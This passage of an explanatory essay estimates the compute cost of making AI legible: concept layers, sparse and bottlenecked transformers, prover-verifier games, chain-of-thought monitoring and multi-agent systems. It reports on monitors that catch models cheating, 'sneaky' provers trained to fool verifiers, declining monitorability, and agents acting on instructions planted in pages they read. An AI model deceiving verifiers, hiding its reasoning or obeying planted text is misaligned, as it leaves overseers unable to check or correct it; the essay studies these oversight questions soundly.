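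The concept layer holds 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters and adds about the same share of computation. If the list of concepts stayed fixed, that share would fall below 1% in the largest current models, because the rest of the network grows faster than the layer does. Labelling the text takes additional computation. The labelling model has about 0.6 billion parameters and processed 1.2 trillion tokens, which by a rough calculation took 2% as much computation as training Steerling-8B, not counting the work of compiling the list.

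The loss of ability from the concept layer is harder to measure. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven tests, about 11% lower than the 57.8% average of six open models of similar size. Madsen and colleagues estimate that the other models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Less training would have lowered Steerling-8B's scores even without a concept layer, so this gap does not measure the legibility tax.

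The average also obscures large differences between tests. Steerling-8B did better overall than Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, mainly because of school mathematics, which its developers had added to the training data after a poor early result. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, it scored 46.4%, while the four stronger models scored 64 to 66%. After all the models had been further trained to follow instructions, Steerling-8B scored about 26% below the average of five of them on a partly different set of tests.

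A fairer comparison needs twins, models with the same design and data that differ only in the concept layer. Madsen and colleagues trained such twins at smaller sizes and compared their loss. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a loss of 2.42 corresponds to a typical probability of about 9%. For each family of models, they fitted loss to a power of training computation:

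| Type of model | Exponent without concept layer | Exponent with concept layer |
|---|---|---|
| Writes one token after another | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Fills in blocks of hidden tokens, like Steerling-8B | −0.053 | −0.072 |

This is the "small, fixed scaling offset" that Madsen and colleagues describe, and it can't be read as a compute multiplier. They attribute the steeper exponents to the list of concepts, which is the same in every model. The concept layer therefore makes up 89% of the smallest model and limits its performance. It takes up a smaller share of larger models, which makes the improvement with size look steeper than it is. Taken literally, the exponents would mean that models with a concept layer improve faster than ordinary ones and eventually need less computation.

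The twin models also cover a narrower range of training compute than the thousandfold range Madsen and colleagues mention. The ordinary models were trained with 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations, and those with concept layers with 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁰. The two ranges overlap only across a factor of ten, which is too little to establish that an offset stays fixed.

### Separate streams

*The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, March 2026) changes every layer instead of adding one at the end. The design splits the model's state into two streams. The attention parts write only to the token stream, which starts with the tokens, and the feed-forward parts write only to the context stream, which starts empty. The model can still read the two streams together, but a researcher can tell which kind of part produced which numbers.

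Kerce and Fox also limited how attention heads share information. Each head is a piece of the attention mechanism that can look at different tokens from the other heads. An ordinary transformer blends the heads' results with a large matrix, which would have 266,256 weights in this model. Kerce and Fox's recommended version, Kronecker mixing, replaces that matrix with one number for each pair of heads. With six heads, that makes a table of 36 numbers that a person can read. The strictest version allows no blending and also divides the feed-forward part into isolated channels.

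| Version | Loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Two streams, unrestricted mixing | 2.42 | – |
| Kronecker mixing in attention | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| Isolated heads in attention | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| Isolated heads and feed-forward channels | 2.62 | about 8% |

The baseline already has two streams, so these increases leave out the effect of splitting the state. In another experiment, with a larger vocabulary and less training, the split alone raised loss from 2.58 to 2.67, or about 3.5%. If the effects multiply, the whole design raises loss by about 6% with Kronecker mixing and 12% in its strictest form.

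However, the restrictions also remove weights. A model with isolated channels has far fewer connections than the baseline and does less arithmetic per token, so some of its higher loss may come from its smaller size. All of these models have about 29 million parameters and were trained on grade-school teaching material. Kerce and Fox warn that the performance penalty may be larger for large models trained on ordinary web text.

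### What a small rise in loss costs

An increase of 2.5% sounds negligible, but loss falls so slowly as computation grows that a developer may need a lot more of it to make up the difference. Suppose again that loss is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is training computation. The exponent comes from early work on language models and serves here only as an illustration. If legibility raises loss by a fraction r, the developer has to multiply computation by k so that (1 + r) × k^−0.05 = 1. The compute multiplier is therefore

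k = (1 + r)^(1/0.05) = (1 + r)^20.

A 2.5% rise gives a k of about 1.6, and an 8% rise gives about 4.7. Counting the split into two streams changes the Dual-Stream figures to roughly 3 with Kronecker mixing and 9 in the strictest version.

The amount of computation equivalent to a rise in loss depends on the exponent. With the two exponents that Madsen and colleagues fitted to ordinary models, −0.060 and −0.053, an 8% rise is equivalent to 3.6 and 4.3 times the computation, instead of 4.7. The amount also depends on the minimum possible loss, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. Suppose the minimum is 1.7 and the loss above it falls in proportion to C^−0.15. For a model with a loss of 2.55, a 2.5% rise is then equivalent to about 1.6 times the computation. For a better model with a loss of 2.0, the same percentage rise is equivalent to about 2.8 times, because it is a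 larger share of the 0.3 that computation can still remove. A tax that stays constant as a percentage of loss can therefore equal a larger multiple of computation as models improve.

The conversion also shows how uncertain Steerling-8B's computational overhead is. From their smaller models, Madsen and colleagues predicted that it would reach a loss of 2.61, and it reached 2.72. They reasonably count this as a close prediction, but at an exponent of −0.05, a 4.2% difference in loss corresponds to about 2.3 times the computation. The error may be unrelated to the concept layer, since the developers found that they had hidden too much of the text later in training. But it is too large to distinguish a k of 1.04 from a k of 2.

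### A bottleneck in every layer

Mack and colleagues avoided the conversion with the ParityTransformer, published in July 2026, by training an ordinary model to about the same loss. The ParityTransformer has a bottleneck before the feed-forward part of every layer. The bottleneck represents the incoming state with 48 of roughly 33,000 features and discards whatever they don't capture, so the feed-forward part can act only on features that a researcher can list. The attention part still uses the full state, which also continues to the next layer.

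Comparing the state with all 33,000 features for every token would be slow, so the bottleneck searches in two steps. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, it first treats each of the 2,048 numbers in the state as a feature and keeps the 16 strongest. Each of these is linked to a fixed group of more specific features. The bottleneck scores only the features in those groups, keeps the best 32, and rebuilds the state from all 48.

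The larger model took 20 billion tokens of training to reach a loss of 2.81. An ordinary model of the same size reached 2.83 after 3 billion tokens, so the ParityTransformer needed 6.7 times as much text. It also took 1.22 times as long to process each token. Multiplied together, these give

k = 6.7 × 1.22 ≈ 8.1.

This is the lower end of the 8-to-14 range that Mack and colleagues estimated for this size. The upper end seems to come from their 200-million-parameter model, which needed 9.4 times as many tokens and took 1.47 times as long per token, giving a k of 13.8. A version of the larger model with three levels of features ran 1.55 times slower than an ordinary one. If it also needed 6.7 times as many tokens, its k would be about 10.

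As with the matrix program, k depends on the baseline. Mack and colleagues also trained an ordinary model on a schedule meant for 26 billion tokens and stopped it when it reached the target, after 6.8 billion. Compared with that run, k would be only 3.6. The model with a complete schedule of 3 billion tokens is the fairer baseline, because training normally makes smaller and smaller adjustments towards the end, which lowers loss considerably, and the interrupted run never finished that stage.

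That model was trained on little more than two tokens of text per parameter, whereas a common rule of thumb for efficient training is about 20. A smaller ordinary model trained on more text could probably have reached the same loss with less computation. The ParityTransformer's k might therefore be well above 8 if it were measured against the most efficient opaque model instead of one of equal size.

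Most of this extra computation occurs only in training. The developer processes the extra text once, but the slower processing recurs every time someone uses the model. If the slowdown in use is the same as in training, k is about 1.2 for each answer. For a model that uses half its lifetime computation on training and half on answers, the combined k would be about 4.7. If training took only 10%, it would be about 1.9. A computation-heavy training method therefore increases lifetime computation proportionally less for a popular model than for a rarely used one, provided that the legible model doesn't have to be larger.

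Engineering has already removed part of the slowdown. A plain bottleneck that stores all its features and checks each one made the larger model 3.15 times slower per token, and with three levels of features it ran out of memory. Calculating the directions when needed and searching in steps reduced the factor to 1.22. But even if further work removed the rest of the slowdown, k would fall only from 8.1 to 6.7. Reducing k further would require a model that learns from less text.

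Training the larger ParityTransformer cost about $640. If the same k applied to an ordinary model that costs $100 million to train, the legible version would cost about $810 million.

### A network of mostly zeros

The ParityTransformer shows which features enter a calculation, but the feed-forward part then processes them with millions of dense connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tried to make the connections readable too. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. This makes the model less likely to spread a concept across many neurons and leaves fewer connections to follow. One model needs just nine connections to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark.

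Training starts with an ordinary dense network. After each adjustment, the program keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. Over about the first half of training, it gradually keeps fewer weights. A zeroed weight can return if a later adjustment makes it large enough, so the program must calculate adjustments for all the weights, including the 999 in 1,000 that it will set back to zero.

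Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both for training and for use. They give no derivation for this estimate, which Mack and colleagues also cite, but a simple example suggests where much of the extra computation could come from. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix in which one weight in 1,000 is nonzero has 1,000 working weights, but a GPU that treats it as an ordinary matrix still does a million multiplications for each token. If the working weights were as useful as the same number of weights in a dense network, k would be 1,000.

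GPUs are built for dense blocks of numbers, so skipping the zeros doesn't solve this. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second in its dense-matrix circuits, but only about 60 trillion in the general-purpose circuits that can handle scattered weights. Even a program that skipped every unnecessary multiplication would be about 16 times slower per non-zero weight. Gao and colleagues found that the general-purpose circuits were the better choice when fewer than 1% of the weights were non-zero, but their training method could not yet take advantage of this. When they tried to store less information about the zero weights during training, the models got worse.

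A special chip would not remove the whole difference either. Gao and colleagues argue that any chip that can connect every weight to any input needs extra space for wiring, which leaves less room for arithmetic than on a chip for dense matrices. They conclude that models of this kind are unlikely ever to match the abilities of the leading models. They still see room for improvement, since many neurons in their current models stop working during training and waste computation.

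So far they have also had trouble keeping the models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The models were trained only on Python code, much of it deliberately simple, and usually handled at most 256 tokens at a time. An estimate from models this small is weak evidence of what a general-purpose model would cost.

Gao and colleagues therefore propose using sparse models mostly for research. They trained one alongside an ordinary model, with "bridges" at every layer that translate each model's state into the other's. Customers could use the ordinary model while researchers studied the sparse one. This would remove the overhead from each answer, but training the sparse model would still cost money, and its explanations would be useful only if both models worked the same way. To save more, they suggest training the sparse model only on a narrow subject that matters for safety,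 such as deception.

### How the cost changes with depth

| Design | What people can read | Size | Reported cost | k for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | How much each concept adds to the final scores | 8 billion parameters | 4% of parameters; loss of ability not isolated | At least 1.04, upper limit unknown |
| Dual-Stream, Kronecker mixing | Which kind of part wrote what, and how heads combine | 29 million parameters | Loss up 2.5%, or about 6% with the split | About 1.6, or 3 with the split |
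| Dual-Stream, strictest version | The same, with heads and channels kept apart | 29 million parameters | Loss up about 8%, or 12% with the split | About 4.7, or 9 with the split |
| ParityTransformer | The features that enter each feed-forward part | 1.3 billion parameters | 6.7 times the text, 1.22 times as long per token | About 8 |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Individual connections throughout the network | Up to tens of millions of non-zero weights | Estimate only | 100 to 1,000 |

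The cost rises as the changes reach deeper into the model, from the output layer to the input of every feed-forward part and then to every weight. The Dual-Stream Transformer fits this pattern less well, because it changes every layer but may still cost less than the ParityTransformer. However, it shows only where information came from and where it can go, not what the information means.

Four projects with different data, sizes and baselines can't establish a trend, so comparisons within each project are more informative. In Kerce and Fox's work, isolating only the attention heads raised loss by 3.3%, and isolating the feed-forward channels as well brought the total increase to about 8%. When Gao and colleagues kept a model's total size fixed, fewer non-zero weights gave simpler circuits but higher loss. Removing Steerling-8B's residual would have made its output layer fully explainable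 in terms of concepts, but its developers found the trade-off unacceptable.

Some changes, however, improved legibility without hurting performance. Kerce and Fox stopped attention from changing the token stream at all, and loss did not increase. Using 16 heads instead of 4 in a model of the same width made the heads more specialised and slightly reduced loss. Gao and colleagues found that a wider network with the same number of non-zero weights was more capable and easier to interpret.

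That last result suggests that width matters as much as depth. A wider network can rely less on superposition because it has more room. This seems to benefit the model, but a GPU still spends compute on the zero weights. Weight-sparse transformers therefore have the most to gain from better hardware and software, while the ParityTransformer's overhead comes mainly from slower learning.

No one can yet say how much of either cost is inherent. Liedtke showed how little of Mach's overhead the processor required, which gave other engineers a target. No one has similarly calculated how much extra text a ParityTransformer must process.

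### Beside the software figures

By ratio alone, these overheads look similar to those of software abstractions. Steerling-8B's extra 4% is less than the 8% that Linux lost by running on L4. The ParityTransformer's k of 8 equals the gap between readable and finely tuned C in the matrix task, and is within the factor of five to ten for programming systems before FORTRAN. The estimate for weight-sparse transformers starts above the factor of 47 to 72 for arithmetic done in Python itself.

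Weight-sparse transformers are fairly comparable to Python because both add overhead to the inner loop every time they run. Python programmers can avoid most of that overhead by calling NumPy. But moving a weight-sparse model's hardest computations into a dense network would make the part people most want to understand harder to read.

The ParityTransformer's factor of 1.22 per token is the figure to compare with Java's factor of up to 3, since both recur with use. The extra training text is more like the work of building a compiler, which the developer does once. But a compiler works for every program in its language, whereas a developer would have to repeat the extra training for each new model.

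Steerling-8B is a poor analogue of L4, although their overheads are similar. L4 put boundaries around the parts of a running system, while Steerling-8B's concept layer leaves the network that recognises the concepts as opaque as before. Steerling-8B is more like a program with unreadable code that keeps an accurate record of its last step. Such a record can be well worth a 4% overhead, but rewriting the program to make it readable would probably add more.

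The Dual-Stream multipliers depend on an assumed exponent, so they shouldn't be compared with measurements from timed programs. A programmer can time two programs that give identical answers and calculate k directly. Kerce and Fox could do something similar by measuring how much training each version needs to reach the same loss, as Mack and colleagues did.

The software figures also come mostly from mature products. Early microkernels and JavaScript engines were much slower than later ones, and the ParityTransformer's efficient bottleneck shows that a first attempt at legible AI can also improve quickly. But early microkernels already ran complete operating systems, so their users knew the overhead on real work. The highest overheads in the table, by contrast, come from models far too small for most of the jobs people now give AI.

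## What readable reasoning and multi-part AI systems cost to run

Developers can also have a network produce text that people can check, without changing its internals. Most leading models already write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, because it improves their answers. Unlike weight-sparse training, this approach works on the largest models. But the reasoning may be hard to follow, and making it clearer can lower accuracy or take more computation.

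### Training a model to be checked

The term "legibility tax" comes from an experiment at OpenAI in which Kirchner and colleagues trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school math problems. When they rewarded the model only for correct answers, its accuracy rose, but its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. They also grew longer because the model solved each problem in several ways. Human contractors, given 45 seconds per solution, could reliably judge whether the model's original solutions were right, but they were slower and less accurate with the later ones, especially on problems the model often got wrong.

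Kirchner and colleagues used a prover-verifier game to keep the solutions readable. The prover writes solutions, and the verifier, a much smaller model, estimates whether each one is correct. Each round starts by training a verifier on correct and incorrect solutions from earlier rounds. The prover is then trained in two roles. The helpful role earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky role earns one for incorrect solutions that convince it. The sneaky solutions expose the verifier's mistakes, so the next verifier is harder to fool and sets a stricter test for the helpful prover.

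By the end of training, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the original ones, and the prover solved far more problems than it had at the start. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the correctness-only model.

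That difference doubles the share of wrong answers, from 20% to 40%. Under Leike's conversion, the developer could let the legible model try each problem twice and keep the better answer. If the attempts failed independently, at least one would be right 1 − 0.4² = 84% of the time, so a k of 2 would more than make up the loss. But a model that misreads a problem once will probably misread it again, and the developer also needs a way to identify the right answer, so the real k is likely to be higher.

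The result also depended on the verifier's size. The game worked when the verifier had about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's training computation. When it had only a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and the provers were weak. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to read. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better settings would have fixed both failures, but it makes sense that the legibility tax depends on the reader, because a solution has to spell out more for a weak reader than for an equally capable one.

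### Translating the solution afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their experiment overstated the legibility tax, because the model had to use the same text to find the answer and present it. They suggested letting one model reason freely and training another to turn the result into a readable solution.

Kim and Lee built such a system from two copies of a small open model, Llama 2 7B. They trained one copy, the solver, only to get answers right. The other, the translator, learned through a prover-verifier game to rewrite the solver's work so that a smaller model could check it, while keeping the solver's final answer. They tested it on 1,024 grade-school problems:

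| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Single model trained with the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. The ordinary game did much worse in Kim and Lee's version than in OpenAI's, perhaps partly because theirs gave the model no room to reason before it wrote its proof. The translations became shorter and better organised during training, which is encouraging, but Kim and Lee ran no tests with human readers, so they haven't shown that people make fewer mistakes when checking them.

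The translator avoids a loss of accuracy but requires extra computation. Since both models are the same size, a translation as long as the original solution roughly doubles the computation for each answer. A developer can reduce this overhead by running the translator only when somebody wants to check an answer. If people check 5% of answers, the average k across all answers is about 1.05.

The translator works rather like a compiler in reverse, turning what the machine produced into a version for people. However, a compiler has to preserve what the whole program does, while Kim and Lee count a translation as faithful if it ends with the same answer, even if it gets there by a different route.

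Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility, which lets a reader verify that a solution is correct, from explainability, which concerns how the model reached it. How the model reached a solution hardly matters for a mathematics problem, because a valid proof is valid wherever it came from. But a person whose loan application a bank has refused wants to know the actual reason, and a translator trained to match only the decision could supply a plausible reason that played no part in it.

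### The monitorability tax

People who want to know what a model is doing, not just whether its answer is right, need to see the original chain of thought. Usually another model reads it first, looking for signs of problems such as cheating on a task. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 tests of how well such a monitor can predict a model's behaviour. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and answers. Models also tended to be easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer.

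OpenAI trained a series of models whose initial training computation varied by a factor of about a hundred. It ran each with different amounts of reasoning and compared those that did equally well on science, mathematics and programming tests. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly. The smaller model was easier to monitor, but it used more computation per answer. OpenAI calls this extra computation a monitorability tax.

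The computation for each token is roughly proportional to a model's size. If a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters writes 2,000 tokens and one with 25 billion needs 16,000 to perform equally well, the smaller model uses twice as much computation, so k is 2.

But for the same money, the developer could have let the larger model write 4,000 tokens, and it would probably have done slightly better than either. OpenAI also uses "monitorability tax" for this second loss, which it describes as a small reduction in capability for a large gain in monitorability. The user may also have to wait longer, which OpenAI didn't include in its comparison. OpenAI trained each size of model only once, and one model was noticeably out of line with the others, so the exact tradeoff between capability and monitorability is uncertain.

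A cheaper method is to question the model after it has answered. For instance, OpenAI asked models whether they had used a hint they were given, and let the monitor read the reasoning they produced before replying to that question. The follow-up questions made the models easier to monitor, particularly when they had reasoned little the first time. As with translation, the developer pays for this step only on the answers it decides to inspect.

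A monitor a tenth the size of the model, reading every token once, would add very roughly 10% to the computation, and more if it wrote out its own reasoning. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it began monitoring all outside customers' use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says this has a "significant compute cost" but gives no amount. So a leading developer in a competitive market has accepted an overhead for oversight that customers did not obviously ask for. This is some evidence against Leike's doubts, though it would be stronger if the overhead were known to exceed 10%.

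Developers may also have to give up some training methods. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI has tried not to reward or punish the content of its models' reasoning, so that the models have no direct incentive to hide anything there. If training on the reasoning would have made the models more capable, the lost improvement is also part of the legibility tax, although it doesn't add to the computing bill.

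### Pressure to reason less

Long reasoning is expensive, so developers have a reason to shorten it. One way is a length penalty, which gives a model less reward for a correct answer if it used more tokens than its other attempts at the same problem. If the penalty halves the reasoning without lowering accuracy, the developer saves nearly half the cost of writing each answer. A model that keeps its full reasoning then has a k of almost 2. That model hasn't changed, but as with the matrix program, it looks more expensive because the baseline has improved.

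*Side effects of length penalty in RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested a length penalty on Alibaba's small model Qwen3-4B. The model became more inclined to take shortcuts, but the experimenters found no critically bad effects. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) treats compressed reasoning as one cause of poor monitorability. It found that further training could substantially restore what compression had removed, by encouraging the model to keep as much information as possible about the final output in its chain of thought. Part of the loss may therefore be avoidable, but keeping more information may take more words.

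In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,000 chains of thought from 12 models and measured how much incomplete versions helped weaker models finish the task. Those from the best-performing models and from the most efficient ones helped least. A more capable model may leave out steps it doesn't need, as an expert does when talking to a colleague.

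*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found that allowing small models to write more during training could limit the improvement in monitorability, even when it raised performance. The subject matter of the training also made a large difference. The paper scored monitorability by multiplying the share of relevant cases that a monitor caught by the share of other cases that it correctly cleared, so a monitor that was right 80% of the time on both would score 0.64.

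When Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics, code and science, its best monitorability score was 0.54. Another 600 training steps on following precise instructions raised the best score to 0.64. A smaller model improved from 0.42 to 0.57. The developer pays for those steps only once. Monitorability did not reliably improve with ability, so developers who want both need to measure them separately.

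The trend is less favourable in the newest large models. OpenAI's December 2025 study found that two of the company's large training runs had not materially reduced monitorability. Nine months later, the company reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation as describing a significant decline "across most output token lengths". Customers therefore can't restore Sol's level of monitorability just by paying for Astra to reason at the same length.

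Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, so a model that is harder to monitor does not necessarily behave worse. But when it does behave well, developers have less evidence about why.

Pachocki writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on reading its models' reasoning is "progressively diminishing". Two of the causes he gives affect the likely cost of legibility. Models have become much better at solving problems without writing out any reasoning. Their reasoning is also increasingly mixed with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages.

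Until recently, developers wanted chains of thought for their own purposes and got readability as well, as they do with Python. If a model no longer needs the words to reach its answer, they become an added expense, and someone has to justify keeping them. Pachocki hopes OpenAI can reverse the decline, partly by combining the chain of thought with monitors that read a network's internal state.

### Dividing the work among agents

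Developers can also divide a task among several agents, each a language model with its own instructions and perhaps its own tools. The agents exchange messages, much as microservices do, and people can read those messages.

*A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) compares one agent with several on the same questions about medical check-ups. The multi-agent version cost 2.02 times as much per question, or 1.93 cents instead of 0.95. It made 1.7 times as many calls to a language model and generated 1.9 times as many tokens. Users waited only 1.31 times as long because some of the agents worked at the same time. The multi-agent answers were about a third longer, so part of the extra cost came from their length and not from coordination.

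*Agent Capsules* (2026) explains where much of this overhead comes from. Each call resends the shared instructions, background and earlier results, so four agents that need the same 5,000 tokens of background process 20,000 in total. Each call also has a fixed delay before the model begins to write. Combining the four agents' tasks in one call would remove the repetition and up to three-quarters of the fixed delay. As in Google's Service Weaver prototype, developers could then divide the system into parts that suit people without the machine having to run those parts separately.

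If the total number of tokens is limited, coordination also leaves less room for reasoning. *PACE* (2026) estimates how much is left for each call:

tokens for reasoning = (B − total coordination tokens) / (K × T),

where B is the total budget, K is the number of agents and T is the number of rounds in which they exchange messages. With a budget of 20,000 tokens, four agents that each need 1,000 for coordination and talk for two rounds have 16,000 / 8 = 2,000 per call. A single agent with the same 1,000-token overhead has 19,000 for one continuous line of reasoning.

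Information lost in messages between agents may be why single agents do well in fair comparisons with multi-agent systems. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave both kinds of system the same number of reasoning tokens for questions that require combining several facts. Across several families of models, single agents matched or beat the multi-agent systems. The paper connects this result with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. An agent's message can't contain more information about the original question than the agent had, and it may contain less.

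Several agents can still have an advantage when a single agent would have to work through a long or cluttered text. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), a team of agents based on a model with 8 billion parameters took 7.9 seconds per question, while the same model working alone took 21.8, giving a k of 0.36 for time. The single agent reread its whole history every time it used a tool, whereas the team's members received short, separate prompts. The team's accuracy was also close to that of much larger single models.

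A system that uses fewer tokens can take longer to finish. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (2025) added a supervisor that filtered what agents received, which reduced total tokens by about 36% but made tasks take 37% longer. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), on industrial equipment maintenance, single-agent runs used nearly twice as many tokens as multi-agent runs, but the multi-agent runs took longest. The two groups worked on different kinds of question, so this doesn't show that splitting the same job among several agents would have saved tokens.

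### Whether messages make a system easier to check

These comparisons mainly weigh the overhead against accuracy and speed rather than ease of checking, so they offer little evidence that developers will pay twice as much for legibility. If a single agent does equally well with the same number of tokens, a developer interested only in performance should use one. A developer who still divides the work and accepts a k of 2 must value something else, such as easier maintenance or the chance to inspect intermediate results.

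Messages between agents make it easier for people to find errors. To work out which river flows through a novelist's birthplace, one agent might identify the novelist, another the town and a third the river. If the second agent names the wrong town, a person who sees the wrong answer can find the error by reading two short messages. With a single agent, the same error might be somewhere in thousands of tokens of reasoning. A developer could also check each message automatically and stop the work before a mistake spreads.

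In a multi-agent system, one agent may find two towns with the same name and pass on only one. The message looks clear, so a reader can't tell that there was any doubt about which town was meant. Dividing the work into smaller parts makes each message easier to read, but it also creates more points where information can be lost.

Pachocki's concern about supervised messages also applies to messages between agents. A developer who wants agents to communicate well will probably reward clear and useful messages, which is the kind of training pressure OpenAI has tried to keep off private reasoning. The messages may then become more pleasant to read without becoming a better guide to why an agent acted.

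Agents are also weaker boundaries than Parnas's modules, which a programmer can rely on without looking inside. An agent told to find a birthplace may misunderstand the request, answer a different question or act on an instruction in a page it has read. Its interface is ordinary language, which guarantees very little about the reply. A person who needs to be sure of the result still has to read the agent's reasoning as well as its messages, which in the health system would mean nearly twice as much text.

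## Whether the extra cost buys human understanding

Using longer reasoning, more training or a sparser network to make an AI system more legible makes sense only if people end up understanding the system better. Researchers have studied this kind of question for longer in software than in AI, timing programmers and quizzing them about code since the 1970s.

### How much readable code helps

Programmers spend much of their day understanding existing code. In *Measuring Program Comprehension* (2018), Xin Xia and colleagues tracked 78 professional developers over 3,148 working hours and found that they spent about 58% of that time on comprehension.

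Clear names make this work faster. In *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend* (2017), Johannes Hofmeister, Janet Siegmund and Daniel Holt had 72 professional developers look for faults in short programs. The developers worked 19% faster when names were whole words instead of letters or abbreviations, so they needed 16% less time. If all of a programmer's reading benefited equally, clear names would save 0.58 × 0.16, or about 9%, of total labour, and s in the break-even rule would be 0.09. Clear names also add no overhead in a language like C, because the compiler normally leaves them out of the running code.

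The evidence on modules is less consistent. In 1981 Scott Woodfield, Hubert Dunsmore and Vincent Shen gave 48 experienced programmers different versions of the same program and a 20-question quiz. Those whose version was organised around its data, much as Parnas recommended, scored best. In a 2004 experiment, Erik Arisholm and Dag Sjøberg had 99 consultants and 59 students modify a program that came in two designs, one with most decisions in a central part and the other with decisions spread over many cooperating parts. Senior consultants worked faster with the second design, but students and junior consultants had serious trouble with it.

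Studies of commercial code report larger effects. *Code Red* (2022), by Adam Tornhill and Markus Borg, covers 39 codebases. Developers took 124% longer on average to resolve an issue in the lowest-rated code than in the highest-rated, and the lowest-rated code had 15 times as many defects. Tornhill's company sells the tool that produced the ratings. Daniel Sturtevant's 2013 MIT thesis, on one software company, estimated that differences in architectural complexity could account for a 50% drop in productivity. Neither study was an experiment, and tangled code may do harder jobs, which would take longer even if the code were well written.

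Sjøberg and colleagues controlled for this by hiring six developers to make the same changes to four systems that did the same job. Their *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort* (2013) tested 12 patterns that textbooks treat as signs of bad design. After they adjusted for each file's size and number of changes, none of the 12 was significantly associated with extra work.

Experiments of this kind are hard to get right. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) cites a catalogue of 39 factors that may influence their results. Readable code probably saves labour, but these studies are compatible with an s anywhere from almost zero to about a half.

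### Small circuits

Researchers have mostly tested legible AI models by measuring how short an explanation is, or by altering the part of the model that the explanation mentions and checking whether the output changes as expected. They have less often timed or quizzed people.

Gao and colleagues gave their weight-sparse models 20 simple tasks in Python, each with two possible answers. For each task, a pruning program searched for a circuit, the smallest set of nodes (neurons and similar parts) that could still do the task well with all other nodes held at their average values. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same prediction error.

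The circuit that closes quoted text has 12 nodes. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. At the end of the quoted text, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening mark and copies its type from the second.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or, if the list is nested inside another, with two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. If two open brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, two among 200 give only 0.01. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close a long nested list with only one bracket, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is better evidence of understanding than the size of a circuit, because the explanation let the researchers predict a failure they had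 not yet seen.

However, the team spent roughly a researcher-day explaining each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. At that rate, one person would need about four years to explain a thousand such behaviours. In the circuits for harder tasks, many nodes also had other functions, so they had no single clear meaning.

### An explanation can be clear and wrong

An explanation is faithful if it describes how the model reaches its output. Suppose a model must finish the sentence "When Leo was at the market, Mia phoned" with "him" or "her". It could match the gender of the first person, or it could choose the opposite of the second person's gender. Both rules are easy to read, and both give "him". If Samuel replaces Mia, the first rule still gives "him", but the second gives "her".

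A 2026 replication of Gao and colleagues' work, with models trained on simple English stories, included a task of this kind. One sparse model was right 89% of the time when the two people differed in gender and 81% when they did not, so it must mostly have used the first rule. The researcher pruned this model 100 times, using only sentences in which the genders differed. The resulting circuit met the accuracy target in 77 runs, but many of those circuits followed the second rule, so they misdescribed the model even though they were small and readable.

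The researcher also tried a nonsense task, in which the right answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had never learned to do this, yet pruning produced a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time, with about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the ordinary pronoun task. Pruning enough of a network can evidently create a mechanism that the full network does not use.

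The replication confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits than dense ones. It set the unused nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues held them at their averages, which may give larger but more faithful circuits. The results count against the pruning method more than against sparse training. They don't undermine the prediction about long lists, because Gao and colleagues tested it on the complete model.

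### One weight at a time

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) studies each weight separately, which makes pruning unnecessary. The researchers set one weight to zero and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed. A language model then read those passages and wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

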